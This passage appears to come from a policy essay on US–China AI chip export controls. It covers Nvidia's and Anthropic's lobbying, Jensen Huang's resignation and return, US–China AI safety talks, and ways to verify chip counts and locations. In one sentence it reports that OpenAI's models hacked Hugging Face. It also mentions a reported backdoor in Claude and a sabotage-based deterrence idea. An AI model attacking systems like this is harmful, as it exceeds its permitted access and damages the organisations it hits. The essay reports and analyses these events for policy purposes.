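| Nvidia | $0.62m | $1.9m | $1.25m |
| AMD | $1.1m | $1.5m | – |
| Anthropic | $0.92m | $1.0m | $1.97m |
| Microsoft | – | $2.0m | About $3m |
| Meta | – | $5.8m | Nearly $6m |

These amounts are tiny compared with what was at stake. In 2025, Nvidia spent about $1 on lobbying for every $4,000 it earned from Chinese customers in roughly the same period.

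Lobbying spending is also a poor guide to results. Nvidia tripled its spending in the third quarter of 2025, but the administration agreed to license the H20 just two weeks into that quarter. Anthropic, which wants tighter controls, spent over 50% more than Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026, but H200 exports remained legal.

Lobbying disclosures have large gaps. A company lists the issues it lobbied on but not how much it spent on each. Nvidia's filing for the last quarter of 2025, as reproduced by Quiver Quantitative, covers export controls and two chip bills, but also quantum computing, energy and workforce development. Employees count as lobbyists only if they spend at least a fifth of their time on such work, so the disclosures contain little about a chief executive's visits to the president.

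Companies also lobby through trade associations. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, helped direct a nearly $10.5 million campaign at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he is a longtime board member. According to CBS's sources, Teter spoke several times a day with government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

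Spending has kept rising. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. (POGO's figures imply about $6.1 million for the second quarter, while Issue One's add up to $4.4 million, so the two groups evidently count differently.)

### The H20, the GAIN AI Act and the H200

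The H20 decisions show that a meeting with Trump is weak evidence of influence over policy. In early April 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club that reportedly cost $1 million a head. On 9 April, NPR reported that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after that dinner. The same day, the government told Nvidia it would need a licence. Huang met Trump again in July, shortly before the administration reversed the ban. The April dinner did not prevent the licence requirement, which is a further reason to credit the magnet shortage more than the July meeting for the reversal.

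Nvidia next fought the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The act's supporters attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. The Senate passed its version of the bill by 77 votes to 20 in October 2025, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

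Supporters of the bill argued that chips were scarce. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, quoted in Gizmodo's *Nvidia Hates the GAIN AI Act*, said every advanced chip sold abroad was one the United States couldn't use for its own research and growth. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill would restrict competition worldwide. If Nvidia was right about its customers, the bill would have done it little harm, unless having to prove that no American buyer was waiting would have delayed exports.

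The White House took Nvidia's side. Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that in September David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was urging Republican senators to drop the measure. By 20 November other officials were asking members of Congress to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025). On 3 December Huang met Trump and lawmakers in Washington, and news broke that day that negotiators had left the measure out.

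Huang's visit probably came too late to decide the matter, though Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* connects the visit to the outcome. The House had never put the measure in its version of the defence bill, and the White House had opposed it for more than two months. Nvidia's earlier lobbying may have had more effect, but Sacks had his own reason to object, since the measure conflicted with the administration's plan to flood world markets with American chips.

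Five days later, Trump approved the H200 for sale to China, but Nvidia didn't get everything it wanted. Trump had been open to selling China a weaker version of the newer Blackwell chip, but key cabinet members opposed this, according to TTNews' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*, and China didn't get the chip. Although Nvidia had defeated the GAIN AI Act in Congress, a month later the administration adopted a milder form of the same idea by including a test for domestic shortages in the H200 policy.

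### Companies on different sides

The GAIN AI Act divided Nvidia from some of its largest customers. Microsoft supported it publicly, and Amazon told Senate staff privately that it did too, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Stocktwits. Both run large cloud businesses and would have had first claim on scarce chips. Microsoft had opposed the Diffusion Rule months earlier. These positions are consistent if Microsoft wanted as many chips as possible for its data centres at home and abroad.

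Like Nvidia, makers of chipmaking tools have an interest in open sales. In October 2025 Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, expected the affiliates rule to cost it $600 million in revenue over the following financial year. When a restriction applies only to American companies, Dutch and Japanese competitors can take their orders. The MATCH Act, a bill to press allies to restrict their own tool sales to China, would reduce that disadvantage, but it could also reduce American toolmakers' total sales if allies responded by tightening controls on everyone. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July news item posted by Sen. Jim Banks's office, reports significant opposition to the bill from the technology industry.

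Anthropic is the clearest example of an AI company that lobbies for controls. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company spent a record amount on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, with export controls among its main topics. In January its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling China advanced chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He also argued that if the United States withheld the chips, the race would be between a few American companies, which could agree to slow down. On this view, less trade would make restraint easier, the opposite of what the commercial peace theory predicts.

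Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had less compute. This doesn't fully explain its position, because it gave up revenue in 2025 by refusing to serve companies owned by Chinese groups. Anthropic and Nvidia still disagree about exports, even though Nvidia agreed in November of that year to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

Chinese companies that use AI chips, such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, want Nvidia's, while Huawei, which makes its own, benefits when they can't get them. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi in February 2025 that he was less worried than before about China's lack of advanced chips. China has no equivalent of the American lobbying disclosures, so outsiders can't tell whether Huawei influenced Beijing's import policy or only benefited from it.

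In both the US and China, some companies gain from open trade in AI chips and others gain from restrictions, and each government can find a powerful firm to support either policy. The theory that commerce promotes restraint does not account for this division, because it treats business as one interest.

### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Huang's case for selling to China is mainly about software. He estimates that about half the world's AI researchers are Chinese. If they use Nvidia's chips, he argues, they write programs for CUDA, which makes American hardware more useful to everyone else. If they can't buy those chips, they write for Huawei's, and Huawei gains the money and experience to compete in other countries. In May 2025 Huang called the export controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to about 50%.

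The software argument has some support. DeepSeek's work with Huawei is improving the tools that other developers will need if they want to leave Nvidia. More US chip sales to China might have delayed this, and a delay would be valuable if Huawei would otherwise have gained many foreign customers.

The argument is weaker for the supply of chips. Suppose each Nvidia chip sold to China causes Chinese companies to buy $d$ fewer chips of equal power from Huawei. China gains $1-d$ chips now. The sale reduces China's computing power in the long run only if the lost orders later reduce Huawei's output by more than $1-d$ chips. If $d$ is 0.2, Huawei would have to lose more than 0.8 of a chip in future production for each Nvidia chip sold. In 2026 $d$ is probably small, because a memory shortage limits Huawei's output and it can sell nearly everything it makes.

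Huang has also given a good reason to doubt that China would accept dependence on American chips. When CNN asked him in July 2025 whether Nvidia's chips might help the Chinese military, he said the military wouldn't rely on them because Washington could limit access at any time. Chinese officials planning the rest of the economy can reason the same way, and Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" encouraged them to.

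China's dependence on Nvidia would give Washington leverage only if Washington could credibly threaten to stop sales. Nvidia lobbies to make a cutoff less likely. If it succeeds, China has less to fear and may buy more, but Washington has less leverage. If the threat stays credible, China has a strong reason to replace Nvidia. Supporters of sales therefore can't count on China feeling secure enough to depend on Nvidia while also yielding to threats of a cutoff. Sales could still bring the United States other benefits, such as money for research and a wider market for CUDA.

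Nvidia lobbies to sell chips to China while encouraging the belief that the United States must win an AI race. This probably persuades Washington more than an appeal to better relations would, but it also confirms Beijing's suspicion that the sales are part of a strategy to hold China back.

### The race as a reason not to regulate

American technology companies cited competition with China to argue against regulation well before the current AI boom. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018, a photographer captured his notes. His notes for answering proposals to break up Facebook included a warning that this would strengthen Chinese companies.

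AI companies now make similar arguments. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for protection from state AI laws and for the right to train on copyrighted material. It warned that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use such data freely and American ones couldn't. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had proposed a licensing agency for powerful AI to senators in 2023, but two years later he told them that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. In November 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race, and blamed American state regulations and China's cheaper energy. He later said China was "nanoseconds behind" and that America should race ahead.

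As with the GAIN AI Act, these companies had more success with the White House than with the Senate. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, arguing that American companies must be free of burdensome regulation to win the AI race.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight. Anthropic opposed the ban on state laws and supported a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

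Some rules would set American developers back more than others. Publishing a safety plan takes a few employees' time, while waiting months for permission to release a model could erase much of a lead that is only months long. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to register generative AI services with the government and assess their security before offering them to the public, so a similarly strict American rule would not obviously put American companies at a disadvantage.

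The argument for looser regulation is also hard to reconcile with the argument for export controls. If controls give the United States a larger lead, American developers can follow safety rules with less risk of falling behind. Amodei accepts this implication. Companies that want both strict controls on China and few rules at home would have to explain why a larger lead doesn't leave time for precautions. Nvidia is inconsistent in a different way. It plays down the danger of selling chips to China, but when states propose regulations, it stresses the danger of China winning.

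Lobbying against safety rules, unlike lobbying over chip sales, directly affects how willing the United States is to accept delays for safety. When a government drops a safety rule because of China, it increases effort in the race, even if the companies that asked for the change also wanted more trade.

### Huang's resignation and return

Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026 that Huang had resigned. It gave no reason, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Founder Jensen Huang Resigns as President, CEO and Board Member* (2026). *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that Huang had admitted an affair with the executive at the centre of the spying allegations.

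Two days before the resignation, lawmakers and campaigners said the allegations made new limits on China's access to chips more likely, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). Huang's closeness to Trump, which had helped Nvidia get its views heard, now gave critics a reason to question every decision that had favoured the company. Four days after the resignation, the administration announced its rule on overseas data centres.

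The scandal probably affected the timing more than the content of these measures. The Treasury had been pressing for action for months. By July, senators had already added three chip bills to their draft of the 2027 defence bill:

- the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress a say in chip exports to China and ban sales of the most advanced chips for 18 months
- the MATCH Act, on chipmaking tools
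- the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track their AI chips abroad to prevent smuggling

Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration in September to remove or soften the bill's chip provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose location tracking in particular. Chinese regulators summoned it in July 2025 over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, and a chip that reports its location to an American company would make Chinese buyers more suspicious. In late October, before the scandal, the White House gave congressional staff its comments on the export measures, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*.

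Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November, days after its chair had said it "does not intend" to do so (Nolan 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Trump had publicly called for Huang's return the day before. Trump said that the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct and that Huang's return posed no security risk (Orton 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Officials told CBS News that Trump intervened because of economic concerns. He may also have had a personal interest, since The Washington Post found that his accounts held between $13 million and $62 million of Nvidia shares at the end of August (cited in Shalev 2026, *Trump Gave Nvidia's Board The National Security ‘Assurance' It Needed*). This doesn't show that the shares affected his decision.

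Huang's quick return makes the episode weaker evidence that security overrides commerce. Security concerns helped force out the head of the world's most valuable company, but the president brought him back in eleven days. Those concerns had a more lasting effect on policy, since the data-centre rule stayed in force after his return. Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls and began looking for a chief compliance officer.

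Pressure on Nvidia has continued. *Nvidia's Tim Teter faces Congress as DOJ subpoenas Nvidia as a witness* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has subpoenaed the company as a witness and that Teter answered questions from a House committee behind closed doors on 2 December. MLex's *Nvidia scandal sparks renewed push for AI chip export controls* reports that Democrats, who have called for closer oversight of chip exports, will soon control Congress. In late November, members of both parties were still pressing for the Chip Security Act.

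The AI Overwatch Act would do more to reduce Nvidia's influence. Nvidia's biggest successes, on the H20 and H200, were decisions the president could make alone. If Congress banned sales of the most advanced chips, even a president who agreed with Huang couldn't license them until the ban expired.

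## The record of US–China cooperation on AI safety

If trade in chips makes the United States and China more willing to cooperate, talks on AI safety should take place after chip rules loosen and falter after they tighten. This is hard to test because the two governments have opened official talks on AI risks only twice, first under President Biden and then in Trump's second term. They held no dedicated meeting on the subject between May 2024 and September 2026.

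### Geneva, Lima and the long gap

In November 2023, a month after BIS stopped Nvidia from selling China the A800, Biden and Xi Jinping met in San Francisco and agreed to hold the first US–China talks on AI. Two weeks earlier, China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union accepted that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI. Both governments called the talks constructive and agreed that AI poses risks, as Keaten and Chan (2024) report in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*. But the Americans also said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American "restrictions and pressure" on their AI industry.

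*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to stabilise the overall relationship, as climate talks once had, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The talks produced no joint statement or project.

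In November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the most specific joint statement on AI that the two countries' leaders had made, but it probably required neither side to give anything up. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that each side would have kept humans in control anyway, and that the negotiation was only about when and how to say so.

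About two weeks later, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory. No second round of talks followed. Trump took office in January 2025, and in April *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) noted that the new administration hadn't indicated whether it would continue the talks.

### From Mythos to Shenzhen

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws and that the company would not release it publicly. Trump and Xi met in Beijing five weeks later. On 19 May China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI.

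The White House fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but does not mention AI. Yet Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called the planned AI talks one of the summit's three most important achievements, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". The White House may have left out the dialogue because it was arguing at home that regulation would make the US lose the race.

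In New York on 20 September, Bessent proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. China's state news agency listed AI among the subjects discussed but didn't address the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. That morning, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him and said AI must always stay under human control (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

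This time both governments announced nearly the same agreement. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House also announced both, but added that the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese list uses "AI" throughout and doesn't mention a new name.

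Both lists left open questions that matter more than the disagreement over the name. It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

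Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its rule on overseas data centres. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said he wouldn't allow strong regulation of AI.

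AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent was more specific the next day, saying the leaders had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without a human involved. This would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to other uses of force, but both accounts of the Shenzhen agreement come from the American side. Nobody has said how either country could check that the other was complying.

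### Whether chip policy moved first

The table sets each contact beside the latest major change in American chip rules.

| Contact on AI risks | Latest change in chip rules | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement to hold talks, November 2023 | Tightened, October 2023 | 1 month |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Tightened, October 2023 | 7 months |
| Statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | Tightened, October 2023 | 13 months |
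| Agreement to start a dialogue, May 2026 | Loosened, January 2026 | 4 months |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Loosened, January 2026 | 8 months |
| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | Tightened, November 2026 | 3 days |

The first round of talks began soon after Washington tightened its chip rules, so looser rules weren't necessary for talks. They weren't enough to restart talks quickly either. Washington let Nvidia sell the H20 again in July 2025, and the two governments agreed to a trade truce that October, but the AI dialogue didn't resume until 2026.

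It's also doubtful that controls ended the first round. The memory rule of December 2024 came at about the time the round ended, but so did the change of president seven weeks later. Geopolitechs attributes the gap mainly to a lack of American enthusiasm under Trump, and says that chip controls, not safety, dominated the two governments' dealings on AI in that period.

The six rows aren't six independent cases. They belong to two openings, one after a tightening and one after a loosening, which is what one would expect if chip policy made no difference. Close dates are weak evidence too, because Washington changes its rules so often. It tightened or loosened controls on chips, chipmaking tools or design software roughly 15 times in the 50 months to November 2026. If those changes had come at random, the chance of at least one falling within a month of any given meeting would be

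$$1 - e^{-15 \times 2/50} \approx 45\%.$$

A more consistent pattern is that progress on AI came when the two presidents met. They agreed to every item in the table at a summit, except the Geneva talks, which an earlier summit had set up. The trade truce may therefore have helped by giving Trump and Xi a reason to meet three times in 2026. Trade would then have helped cooperation, but this benefit depends on soybeans, tariffs and rare earths at least as much as on chips.

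### Bargaining, resentment and alarm

In safety talks, Washington could offer to loosen its chip controls in exchange for commitments from China. It might let China buy better chips, for example, if China tested its models for dangerous abilities or limited its largest training runs. Looser controls were among Xi's main requests in September, so Beijing would presumably make concessions in return. In Le and colleagues' simulation, AI agents told to work with their rivals came up with a similar exchange of compute for safety commitments.

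Neither government has made such a deal yet. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded from September's talks. The administration does trade chip concessions for other things, as it did with the H20 and rare-earth magnets in 2025. But it was under pressure to make that trade because a magnet shortage threatened to close car plants, and it faced no similar pressure to get safety commitments from China.

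MacCarthy and Schonander oppose trading chips for safety. They want experts to compare methods for testing models and preventing misuse, and each country to act on what it learns for its own reasons. A country whose precautions depend on the other's concessions may drop those precautions if the deal collapses. Chris McGuire, who favours strict controls, also wants to keep chips out of the safety talks, but he hopes the talks will lead to some limits on both countries' AI development.

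Exchanging chips for a promise to test models would also be hard to enforce, because China could stop testing at any time and keep using the chips for years. Washington could reduce this problem by delivering chips in stages or renting them out, but it would still have to find chips that Beijing wants. Bessent has remarked on the "paucity" of Chinese orders for the H200. China would probably offer more in return for memory, chipmaking tools or Blackwell chips, which Washington is least willing to sell.

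Resentment over chip controls could hinder the talks. Researchers at Tsinghua University warn that the cycle of American and Chinese restrictions on each other's AI products could undermine the AI dialogue. Their examples include Bessent's suggestion of sanctions on Chinese AI companies and Alibaba's ban on internal use of Anthropic's Claude after a Chinese government database reported a backdoor in it. Resentment can also make safety proposals look like attempts to hold China back. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says China would share methods for testing models but wouldn't accept being "folded passively" into rules the United States had written alone. Pakistan, a founding member of a Chinese-led AI organisation, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

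Beijing has suspended safety talks in protest at US actions. In 2022 it cancelled meetings on avoiding accidents at sea after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and in July 2024 it halted talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to the island. But it hasn't publicly suspended AI talks over chips, and Xi met Trump as planned three days after the November rule. So resentment over chip controls probably limits what the talks can achieve more than whether they happen. At Geneva, discussing export controls left officials less time to discuss testing models.

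Alarm about AI itself explains the second opening better than chip policy does. MacCarthy and Schonander call the Mythos announcement the turning point. Bessent mentioned the model when explaining why the two countries would talk, and researchers at a leading Chinese foreign-policy institute cited it on the eve of the Beijing summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues for an incident channel partly because one government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. OpenAI's models then hacked the American company Hugging Face during the summer, before Bessent proposed the alert system.

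But alarm also led to new restrictions. Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. On 12 June the US government temporarily restricted foreign access to Fable, a version of Mythos with more safeguards. The government still limits the most capable version to approved American users. A frightening new model can therefore make both governments more eager to talk but less willing to share technology. Controls and talks would then increase together even if neither affected the other.

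Alarm may also fade between incidents. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, partly modelled on the two countries' agreement on safety at sea. They find that such arrangements last when both sides get something practical out of them. The interruption of 2022 suggests that a crisis over Taiwan could halt even regularly scheduled talks.

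### Counting chips to verify an agreement

A limit on training runs would do little if either side could break it unnoticed. Software is easy to hide and copy, but training a leading model takes thousands of chips, and very few companies can make the parts for those chips. An inspector could compare Nvidia's sales with the records of TSMC and the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory. Each H200 contains six stacks of memory, so 600,000 stacks shipped for H200s should correspond to about 100,000 chips. If Nvidia reported only 90,000, it would have to account for the other 60,000 stacks.

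The next step is to find out where the chips are. A chip could answer a coded message from a server at a known place, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds must be within

$$\frac{200 \times 10}{2} = 1{,}000 \text{ km}.$$

It could be in Malaysia but not in Shanghai. Beijing suspects that Nvidia's chips have backdoors, so it would probably insist on examining any such feature itself.

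Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the model weights they are working on. The developer would keep a log of its training, and inspectors would compare the log with records from a random sample of chips. If a banned training run used 1% of a country's registered chips, checking $n$ of them would reveal it with probability $1 - 0.99^n$. A sample of 300 gives a 95% chance of detection, whether the country has 100,000 chips or 10 million.

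That calculation covers only registered chips. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the computing power smuggled into China differ by the equivalent of 16 sites the size of Horinger. A concentrated supply chain makes it possible to count chips, but governments would have had to start keeping records before the chips disappeared.

Chinese self-sufficiency would make chips harder to count. A 10% error in Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for 2026 could hide a site larger than Horinger, and estimates of Chinese output are much less certain than that. Washington would also no longer be able to respond to a Chinese breach of the agreement by stopping deliveries.

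Verification would still be possible if China became self-sufficient in chips. Chinese production is also concentrated, mainly in SMIC for processors and CXMT for advanced memory, so inspectors could count chips there. They would need Beijing's permission, whereas the United States can learn something about Nvidia's exports without it. Large data centres would also remain visible to satellites, although Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger shows how rough that method is.

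China, in turn, has no independent way to count American chips, which are most of the chips an agreement would have to count. Beijing would have little reason to accept inspections unless TSMC and Nvidia also opened their records to Chinese or neutral inspectors. Foreign chokepoints therefore help Washington monitor Beijing much more than they help the two countries trust each other.

The timing of chip controls therefore matters for safety as well as capability. As long as China still relies heavily on foreign chips and memory, an agreement could use the existing supply chain to count most of China's chips. If controls speed up China's switch to domestic suppliers, they will shorten that period.

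### Sharing chips or denying them

Cullen O'Keefe, an American lawyer, proposed using the chip supply chain as the basis for an international agreement in *Chips for Peace* (2024). The name refers to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave other countries civilian nuclear technology if they promised not to use it for weapons. Under O'Keefe's plan, the United States and its allies would lead a group of countries that commit to regulating their most advanced AI, sharing its benefits widely, and using export controls and other measures to stop countries outside the group from undercutting the rules. Countries would have a reason to join because members would get access to AI, and the group's control of chips would put those left out at a disadvantage.

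The main objection is that this plan offers the least to China, whose membership matters most. A small country without chip factories gains a lot by joining, but China can make its own chips, though they are worse, and in July 2026 it launched its own AI organisation with 29 countries. Its refusal of most H200s also suggests it won't accept much dependence in return for access. If China stayed outside, the group's export controls would look to Beijing much like the present ones. The plan might work better if China helped write the rules, but American officials would then have to share control over the technology they now use as leverage.

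*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, puts more emphasis on denying access to AI chips. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They compare AI chips to the uranium and plutonium needed for nuclear weapons, because both are physical, hard to make and essential to a dangerous technology. They therefore argue that governments should know where every advanced chip is, stop smuggling, and build in features that disable a chip if somebody moves it without permission.

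Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mainly want to keep powerful AI from terrorists and other rogue actors. China shares that interest, so it could in principle run a matching system for Huawei's chips. They address rivalry between great powers with a separate idea, "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each country holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects the others to sabotage its AI projects. The United States could therefore deny chips to terrorists and still sell them to Chinese companies, provided the buyers keep track of the chips. Current American controls go further by trying to hold back China as a whole.

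The chief weakness of denying chips is that running a dangerous model takes far fewer of them than training one. A model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up 1.4 terabytes when stored at four bits per parameter. Sixteen H200s have enough memory to run it, and two servers with that many chips cost about $1.8 million in China in October 2026. A system that lost track of one chip in 10,000 would lose 100 out of every million. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want developers to guard the weights of dangerous models, but MacCarthy and Schonander note that Chinese companies release almost all of their models' weights openly. Denying chips could still delay the training of new models, but it offers much less protection once someone has released a dangerous one.
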